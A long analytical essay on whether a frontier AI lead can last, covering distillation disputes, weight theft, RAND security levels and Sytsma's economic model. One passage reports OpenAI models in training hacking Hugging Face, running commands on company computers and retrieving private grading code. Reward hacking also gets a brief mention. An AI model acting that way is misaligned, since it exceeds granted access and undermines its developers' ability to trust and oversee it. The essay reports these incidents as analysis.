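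Something similar happened after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, the lead would have lasted longer than two weeks, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

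A company can hide how a product works, but selling it reveals that it exists. The surest defence is to delay the announcement, which also delays the revenue. Even a follower that worked out the method on release day would need to train a new model, which takes another three months in Epoch's example. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research. Epoch doubts that replication could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

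### Distillation

Distillation transfers abilities directly from one model to another. A "teacher" model answers many questions, and developers train a "student" model on the answers. In the stricter, original sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output, but a competitor usually sees only the answers.

Distillation is legal and common, and companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two math tests, and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The sizes are in active parameters, the learned numbers a model uses at each step.

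| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student almost matches the teacher on MATH but is far behind it on AIME and GPQA. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A follower can therefore save an enormous amount of compute if it needs only one narrow skill, but it saves less if it needs all of them.

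For a broader estimate, Epoch looked at Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed other open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens (pieces of text). Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models also seem to be several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

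If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about a year behind. If distillation made the follower's compute five times as effective, the lag would fall to less than four months. These rough figures assume that capability depends only on effective compute and that effective compute grows equally fast for both.

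Epoch gives several reasons for caution. Small student models cannot hold all of a large teacher model's knowledge, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Broad reasoning ability usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower has to build systems for that too. The leader might keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. Distillation by itself brings a follower close to the teacher but not past it, although being close improves its chance of overtaking later.

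#### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying can thus begin within a day of a model's release, though the copier still has to train its own model.

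The quantities are large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its own R1 model, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended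 distillation as a standard technique. The documents show that it is widespread in China, but they cannot show how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

Later events were a better test, because American companies began trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Anthropic blocked accounts, tightened identity checks, trained classifiers to spot suspicious patterns of questions and shared information with other laboratories. By November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that such safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for that month. New American restrictions on computing power could push the release into 2027. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, which builds on an older and smaller model and, according to the company,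 performs as well as models three or four times its size.

The defence works only if all the leading companies join in. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to distilling those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other Chinese developers also switched to Google. A follower can therefore get most of the benefit as long as it can access one model near the frontier.

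Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies. The upper end also seems high compared with the rough conversion above, in which a tenfold shortage of compute with no copying produces a lag of about a year. A two-year lead would require the compute gap to widen or AI to speed up the leader's research more than its rivals'.

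### Using the leader's AI to overtake it

Distillation uses a model as a source of training data. A follower might also use the leader's model to do AI research. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could undo the advantage people expect from recursive self-improvement. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps train GPT-7, which helps train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9, taking the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

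If this works, self-improvement is close to a public good. The leader pays for each generation, and everyone who can use the result benefits. The follower would still need enough compute for experiments and a final training run, and it would have to be quicker than OpenAI, which can use GPT-8 for the same purpose. Whitfill's example therefore applies best to a well-funded rival close behind, such as another large American company, and less well to a laboratory with a tenth of the compute.

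OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing systems, but Whitfill asked whether they could enforce this legally or technically. A request to fix a bug in a training program looks much the same whether it comes from a rival laboratory or a university.

The usual reply is that the leader does not have to sell its best model. It could use that model internally and sell a weaker general model, a very capable but narrow one, or finished products made with AI. It could also limit how much work outsiders can buy, which would hinder rivals if useful AI research takes thousands of copies running at once. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought so that competitors cannot train on them. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), accused the company of using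 its best model for frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

The value of holding a model back depends on the pace of progress. If the leader sells each model after six months of internal use, followers always do their research with AI that is six months behind the leader's. That lag makes little difference when capability doubles every year but could leave followers far behind during an intelligence explosion. A contributor to a discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that if companies keep releasing models at the same intervals while progress accelerates, AI will improve smoothly inside the companies and in larger and larger jumps outside them.

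However, withholding costs the leader revenue, which was Christiano's objection to hoarding. It is also hard for two companies that are nearly level, since customers can go to whichever sells the better model. This defence is strongest for a project that is already well ahead, because it can afford secrecy much more easily.

### Stolen weights

Theft gets around all of these restrictions. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that trillions of dollars of investment will count for nothing if China can steal the weights, because a finished AI model is just a large file. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that the file is attractive because it spares a thief the vast compute and data, and the right algorithms, needed to reproduce a frontier model. The thief needs only enough compute to run the copy and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to work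 out from the weights.

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once and can also learn from them some of the methods used to make it. If the thief steals only a training method, it takes months and a lot of compute to benefit from it, but the thief can use it again for later models.

Model weights are easier to guard than training methods, because the files run to terabytes and most employees never need to copy them. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than three years to get out, while a short description of a new training method would take less than a second.

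RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, including bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Its third level of security should withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees. The fourth is meant to stop most routine operations by leading states. One such operation might involve 100 specialists, a year of work and $10 million, and the most capable states can carry out more than 100 a year. The fifth level is meant to counter those states' top-priority operations, each with perhaps 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion.

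Lisa Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level two or moving into level three, with a few perhaps starting on level four. If that is still right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. But spies could have access to a laboratory without having its model weights. Chinese companies would have had little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to learn from Claude if they already had the model. Their government might have the weights and not share them, or it might be waiting to steal a model worth the risk of being caught.

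The leader's own AI can also be an insider threat. Zvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training at OpenAI had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says five of its agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code. That code is far less valuable than model weights, but the agents got it from inside the company, where defences against outsiders do little good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with broad access could also reveal secrets to employees who are not supposed to see them.

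How much a theft helps rivals depends heavily on when it happens. In the hyperbolic example, stealing the leader's weights one month before the end would erase an advantage of 7 to 1, while stealing them two years before the end would erase an advantage of only 1.25 to 1. Rivals therefore have the strongest reason to steal when the leader most needs its lead.

A stolen model also goes out of date. If capability doubles every month and the thief cannot improve its copy, the leader will be 8 times as capable as the thief after three months. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or use the stolen AI to do research, and a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute can run only about a tenth as many copies. A single theft would erase the leader's software advantage but not its hardware advantage, so the lead could grow back unless the thief acted first.

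### Whether copying speeds up too

Forecasters disagree about what happens to these channels when AI makes progress much faster. On one view, even if AI sped up research and industry in the leading country a hundredfold, people would still gossip, change jobs and take products apart at human speed. If foreign engineers needed six months to copy a new machine, the leading country would make what used to be 50 years of progress in that time, and the copy would be obsolete. Espionage may also become harder once AI does most of the research, because there will be fewer people to bribe or hire.

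Others expect copying to speed up along with everything else. New products would ship sooner and spread through the economy faster. Copying a technology is also easier than inventing it, since the copier has an example to study. If AI can make invention a hundred times faster, there is no obvious reason it couldn't speed up copying at least as much.

Much of this disagreement is about who has the AI. Both sides can accept that copying will speed up almost as much as invention if rivals have AI of similar quality. If only the leader has it, human engineers will be copying the work of machines. A rival six months behind falls between these cases. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that assumes a very fast takeoff, such a rival's AI is still worse than the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is a hundred times faster than normal. That AI would speed up copying somewhat,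 but by much less than a hundredfold. In a slower takeoff, the follower's AI would be closer to the leader's and would speed up copying more.

If the leader's AI reached a ceiling and the follower's AI reached the same level, the follower could start copying, at machine speed, whatever the leader had built. The follower would have time to catch up if factories and robots took years to build, but perhaps not if the leader's industry was doubling every few months.

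Followers might not have to wait for their own AI. If two leading projects were nearly level and both sold access to their best models, a German manufacturer could use one project's model to copy technology that an American manufacturer had developed with the other's. A single project that was far ahead and made the new technology itself could refuse to sell the German manufacturer access to its model.

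## How money, chips and use can make a lead permanent

A follower that copies the leader's model still lacks the leader's customers, income and data centres. The leader can use each of these to get more of the others. If it does so fast enough, its lead could keep growing even if rivals copy every new method within months and AI contributes nothing to AI research.

### Use, income and chips

In one feedback loop, a developer learns from how people react to its model, and the improved model attracts more users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this directly with its Tab model. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, writing for the company, reported that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives them a lot of data on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor trains on this data and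 releases new versions throughout the day.

Cursor measured modest gains when it used live feedback to train its coding agent, Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Such gains might add up over many rounds, but Cursor warns of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing better work. OpenAI has far more users to learn from. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that its models reach more than a billion active users and that their feedback helps shape its research. She did not estimate how much this improves the models.

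Data from use can also help a latecomer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company with many users and no frontier model of its own could therefore get near the front by starting from another company's weights. For its next model, however, Cursor has joined SpaceXAI to train from scratch with ten times as much compute.

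In the other loop, a company sells access to its models and spends the income on chips, which let it train better models and serve more customers. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI that fit this description. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt each year. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if growing demand had led OpenAI to buy the compute.

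Companies also buy chips with outside funding, not just revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it and had committed to about $800 billion of compute. A follower with rich investors or a willing government can buy chips before it has many customers. But investors may prefer to back whoever is ahead, in which case outside funding would strengthen the loop.

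### Sytsma's model of the gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, combines both loops in one model. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time to matter. The definition concerns income and does not cover whether the leader can or will use its wealth to coerce anyone.

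The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more work AI does in the leader's economy. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. All three are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

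The gaps change over time according to three equations:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Δy is the income gap, which depends on the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and machines. If investors adjust quickly, capital flows to wherever it is most productive, and the income gap is Δx + Δz as long as hardware is plentiful. If they adjust slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

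| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI widens the gap | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
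| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

The term with min(Δz, Δh) means the leader learns only from AI it runs. If it wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, the hardware gap determines how fast it learns, and the τ term shrinks the deployment gap towards what the hardware can support.

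A head start is the push from φ, ξ and ψ. A value of 0.5 for φ makes the leader's technology about 65 percent better than the follower's after one year, if nothing else happens. The push lasts for a set number of months and then fades. If the other parameters make the system stable, the gaps then shrink back to zero however large the head start was, but if they make it unstable, even a tiny head start grows. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for the unstable case, so the term describes the forces acting on a lead, not its size.

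### When the gap feeds itself

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts quickly and the head start is over. Suppose also that both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close on its own. Wider use pushes the technology gap up by βΔz, while catching up pulls it down by |λx|Δx. The technology gap therefore grows only if Δz/Δx is larger than |λx|/β. Similarly, the deployment gap grows only if Δz/Δx is smaller than ρ/|λz|.

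Both gaps can grow together only if some value of Δz/Δx satisfies both requirements. That means |λx|/β has to be smaller than ρ/|λz|, which rearranges to

βρ > λxλz.

If this holds, the ratio between the two gaps settles, and each gap keeps the other growing. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It can happen without recursive self-improvement, because λx can be negative throughout.

If λx = λz = −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own, and the product λxλz is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the gaps close. When β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, so the gaps grow.

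Suppose the leader starts with gaps of 0.1 in both technology and deployment, which makes it about 22 percent richer than the follower. In the weak case, both gaps shrink at 10 percent a year, and after 20 years the leader is only 3 percent richer. In the strong case, the gaps grow at 10 percent a year. After 20 years the leader is about 4.4 times as rich, and after 31 years it is 100 times as rich. So an economic advantage can be decisive in this sense and still take a generation to become overwhelming.

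If hardware is scarce, the relevant loop runs from income to chips, from chips to use and from use to better technology. The gap then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

again with λx negative and with λh + μ negative too. Take λx = λh = −0.2 and β = 0.3. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the gap closes. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so it grows. The tipping point is μ = 0.08.

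Sytsma chose the range of μ to correspond to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year. The bottom of the range is close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the top is something like wartime mobilisation. With these values, the hardware loop runs away only if the leader devotes about 8 percent of its GDP to it. A larger β or slower catching up would lower this requirement.

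A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader down, since the same β of 0.3 was enough for divergence when hardware was plentiful. But the shortage also protects the leader's position if it can afford to build capacity faster than the follower. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies this to DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 model. Efficient methods can close the gap in models, but they do not build data centres or bring AI into use across an economy.

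Slow investment in ordinary capital doesn't change the condition when hardware is plentiful. It delays the growth of the income gap, which gives the follower more time to respond.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody has measured several of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the table. Sytsma did 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment, and each run covered 20 years. A run counts as extreme if the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as the follower. If the two started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year to reach that ratio.

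| Length of head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in 20 to 24 percent of runs whatever the head start, because the stability conditions do not include the head start. A longer head start does matter in the unstable runs, because a larger initial gap reaches the 100-fold mark sooner.

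In the remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, the system is unstable but the leader does not become 100 times as rich within 20 years. On average it is only about 30 percent richer by then. These also count as decisive economic advantages under the study's terminology, although many governments would not see such a gap as a turning point.

The 100-fold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96 percent, λx was positive, which is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop produced the gap in 80 of the others and the development flywheel in two. The flywheel is rare mainly because hardware soon limits the leader's growing use of AI. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with a positive λx and about 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's article.

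Sytsma also simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to prevent this outcome. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines restrictions on the leader's advanced chips with measures to slow its research and hardware expansion. At its strongest, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 percent of cases with one. A milder policy, which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, succeeded in 19.3 percent and 0.8 percent of cases respectively, even at full strength.

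The study concludes that followers should act early, because the same policy has more effect on a small gap than on a large one. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosion-driven cases if it began early enough. But the follower has to know which loop is driving the leader ahead, and the gap may be hard to interpret while it is small.

### What the percentages depend on

These results are the shares of a chosen set of inputs for which AGI makes one bloc 100 times as rich as another, and they depend mostly on one input. A share of roughly 50 percent therefore doesn't mean there is a 50 percent chance of that outcome.

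Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, most runs start by assuming that a technology gap widens itself. Within the other ranges in the table, a positive λx also guarantees that the system is unstable, whether or not hardware is scarce. The study's setup therefore forced more than three-fifths of the runs to diverge, so the simulations are not independent evidence that most leads diverge.

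Drawing λx evenly from its range would give about 2,500 runs with a positive value and 1,500 with a negative one. About 78 percent of the first group reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the second. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but thought λx had only a 20 percent chance of being positive would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of cases instead of half. So the result depends largely on whether λx is positive, a question already raised in connection with recursive self-improvement.

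The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. The calculation assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. Published estimates informed most of the inputs, but the one-quarter figure, which accounts for everything followers learn by copying, is an assumption.

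The ranges for β and ρ are even more speculative. No data exist for either, so the study varies both from 0 to 1. βρ then averages 0.25, while λxλz is at most 0.108 when λx and λz are both negative. If hardware were always plentiful, about 86 percent of the runs with a negative λx would meet the flywheel condition. Cursor's results show that learning from use is real, but they do not establish whether β for a whole economy is 0.01 or 0.5.

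The results for denial also depend on chosen numbers. The strong policy lowers λx by about 0.06, which can turn a λx of 0.03 negative but not one of 0.3, so its failure against most intelligence explosions results partly from the chosen numbers. Its 92.8 percent success rate in the other cases comes from only about 80 runs. The policy also requires a follower with a fifth of the leader's income to restrict the leader's supplies, whereas the best-known real restrictions on AI chips are imposed by the United States, which is ahead, on China.

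Another problem is that the equations are linear and their parameters never change. In the example with β and ρ at 0.3, the leader's economy at first grows about 2 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. By the time it is 100 times as rich, it is growing 46 points faster, and the difference keeps rising. With λx at 0.5, a technology gap of about 10 percent would become a ratio with more than 900 digits within 20 years. No physical system could grow like that for long. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some very large but finite size. Intelligence explosions may also reach a ceiling, and then λx would not stay positive.

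The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. A decisive economic advantage remains possible in an appendix that relaxes this assumption. But while people still do much of the work, adding AI raises output by less, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment. Finally, the model assumes that AI does what its operators want, so a bloc that rushed to build hardware and lost control of the AI running on it would still appear as the winner.

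These objections do not refute the mathematical point that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion if investment and learning from use are strong enough compared with catching up. The simulations do not establish whether they are strong enough, which is an empirical question.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma considers only two blocs, which do not trade goods with each other. Tom Davidson considers a world with more countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He examines whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

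Davidson argues that AGI combined with capable robots could let a country turn output directly into more labour, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so a large country would grow faster than a small one.

Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output, the rest of the world has 40 percent, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other. Each side's growth rate is proportional to its own output, so each grows hyperbolically, as in familiar models of self-improvement. The larger economy's share of world output rises to 67 percent by the time it has doubled in size, 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

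A country or group of countries that tries to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it needs more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded, the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could raise its share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

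Even a country with more than half would lose a lot by cutting itself off from trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months, and one that doubled every month would do so in less than two months. A government that expected such growth might accept the loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

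Suppliers can make the same threat to the leader. A supplier with something the leader badly needs could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months and deal with the second-placed project. The leader's bargaining power depends on how long it expects to be the only project with such advanced AI.

Davidson also argues that if 51 out of 100 equally wealthy people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. This is less of a problem for a single country, whose government can stop part of it from breaking away, or for allies with a strong common ideology.

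A single company would have to grow much more to overtake the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's factories and robots could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months, when its monopoly might already be over. In a later note, Davidson wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if the company's AI had first gone through an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay argued that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and was not attacked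 or strictly blockaded.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Countries behind the frontier can grow very quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AGI might strengthen this effect, because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers. The AI would then help German workers build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there.

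To prevent this, a government would have to keep its own companies from making very profitable sales, even while foreign competitors offered something similar. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from an alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips and tries to outgrow its authoritarian rivals. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

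The lead could still be temporary, since the other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so if a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, the others could not catch up by copying its technology. It is much less clear that a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything, because the others would have good reason to resist.

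If growth speeds up but eventually stops accelerating, the outcome is far less lopsided. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models countries that adopt AI ten years after the richest economies. Growth in those economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and the later adopters go through the same acceleration a decade later. The delay leaves them with about a fifth of the income they would have had without it, and the gap stops widening after year 25. By the same formula, a country only one year behind would end up with about 15 percent less income than if it had kept pace.

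In this model the gap then stays constant. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay based on the same model, considers other outcomes. If the boost from AI is temporary, later adopters catch up because they still benefit from it after the frontier has slowed. They could also catch up while growth remains fast, if it comes mainly from ideas they can copy for free rather than from expensive machines. The gap explodes only if growth at the frontier never stops accelerating.

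## When a late but better-engineered project can overtake

A follower that only copies the leader can at best catch up. To get ahead, it has to progress faster than the leader, and for long enough.

Suppose the follower starts L months late and works s times as fast. After t months, the leader has done t months' worth of work and the follower has done s(t − L). The two are equal when

t = sL/(s − 1).

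If the follower starts six months late and works twice as fast, it catches up 12 months after the leader started. At 1.25 times the leader's speed it catches up at month 30, and at 1.1 times at month 66. A 10 percent speed advantage therefore helps little unless the race lasts more than five years.

For projects already under way, it is easier to count from today. If the leader will cross the threshold that matters in R months, a follower that is L months behind on the same path has to work more than 1 + L/R times as fast to cross it first. For a six-month lag, this gives:

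| Time until the leader crosses the threshold | Speed the follower needs, relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 times |
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 3 times |
| 1 month | 7 times |

Nobody knows where the threshold is, so neither project can read its own position off this table.

The follower also needs a larger advantage if the leader is speeding up. Suppose the threshold is 36 months of work away at the leader's original pace. A follower that starts six months late and works 1.25 times as fast reaches it 34.8 months after the leader started, and wins narrowly. But if each project's research doubles in speed after 12 months' worth of work, because its AI takes over part of the job, the leader reaches the threshold in 24 months and the follower in 25.2. The follower would still have caught up in month 30, as before, but the leader has already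 reached the threshold by then. To win, the follower would have to work more than 1.33 times as fast as the leader did at each stage.

### Where the extra speed could come from

A follower with a better method gains on the leader only until the leader adopts it. If the method lets the follower work twice as fast, it recovers one month of its lag for every month it keeps the method to itself. If the leader copies the method after three months, a six-month lag shrinks to three months and stays there.

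A better method is the most obvious way for a late project to gain speed. AI companies quickly copy one another's methods, so a leader will probably adopt any good idea it notices, but it may overlook some. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, give the example of American Viscose, a rayon maker that did not recognise that polyester could replace rayon. They explain that a new technology often appears while sales of the old one are still growing fast, which makes the threat hard to notice.

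A follower might also start from a cleaner design that can scale further. Such a design may perform worse at first, and switching to it would slow the leader down for a while because the leader has built its software, data and data centres around the old one. A leader with plenty of compute can reduce this risk by testing the new design on a small scale while continuing with the old, but it still has to decide when to switch.

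Existing products can make that decision harder, since a company may delay an improvement that would take sales from something it already sells. This reluctance is common but not inevitable. Gillette kept its lead in safety razors by replacing its own successful brands, and Britain made its own battleships obsolete when it launched HMS Dreadnought. Samsung used the high profits from each new generation of memory chips to develop the next. An AI company probably has less to fear from replacing an old model, since the same customers can pay for the new one. Its bigger problem is that serving those customers takes compute, while a follower with few customers can spend more of its own compute on research.

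Followers also save money because the leader has already paid to try approaches that failed. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the original cost, and duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. If the time needed fell in proportion to the cost, the follower would work about 1.5 times as fast and make up a six-month delay in roughly 17 months. The leader can't get the same savings because it has already spent the money. But the follower's advantage lasts only until it catches up, because from then on it has to discover for itself which approaches fail.

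A late project could overtake the leader if it has more compute. Most of the followers discussed so far have much less than the leaders, but a late project might have a richer owner. Lieberman (2010), in *First mover advantage*, notes that economists often advise established companies to follow quickly instead of going first, because they can expand production and distribution as soon as a market starts to grow. The leader can respond by buying more chips, though it may have to wait for them and for data centres to house them. Doubling a project's compute will not double the speed of its research if a lack of good ideas is holding it back.

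Finally, the leader may pause, either to repair a serious failure or because it decides that its system is too dangerous to develop further until it has solved some safety problem. A four-month pause takes four months off the lead, so in the example with s = 1.25 and a six-month late start, the follower would draw level in month 14 instead of month 30. The leader could avoid this by not pausing, but then it might lose control of its AI. The follower may run into the same problem later, in which case it gains time only if it can use the leader's solution, finds a quicker one, or takes the risk that the leader refused.

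### Tasks on which a weaker model is good enough

A follower can sometimes make up for a weaker model by building better tools around it. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), an economic model of competition in AI, distinguishes the length of a task from its fragility, or how little room it leaves for mistakes. Writing software can take many steps, but a program can run tests and try again. Driving takes simple actions, any of which could cause irreversible harm.

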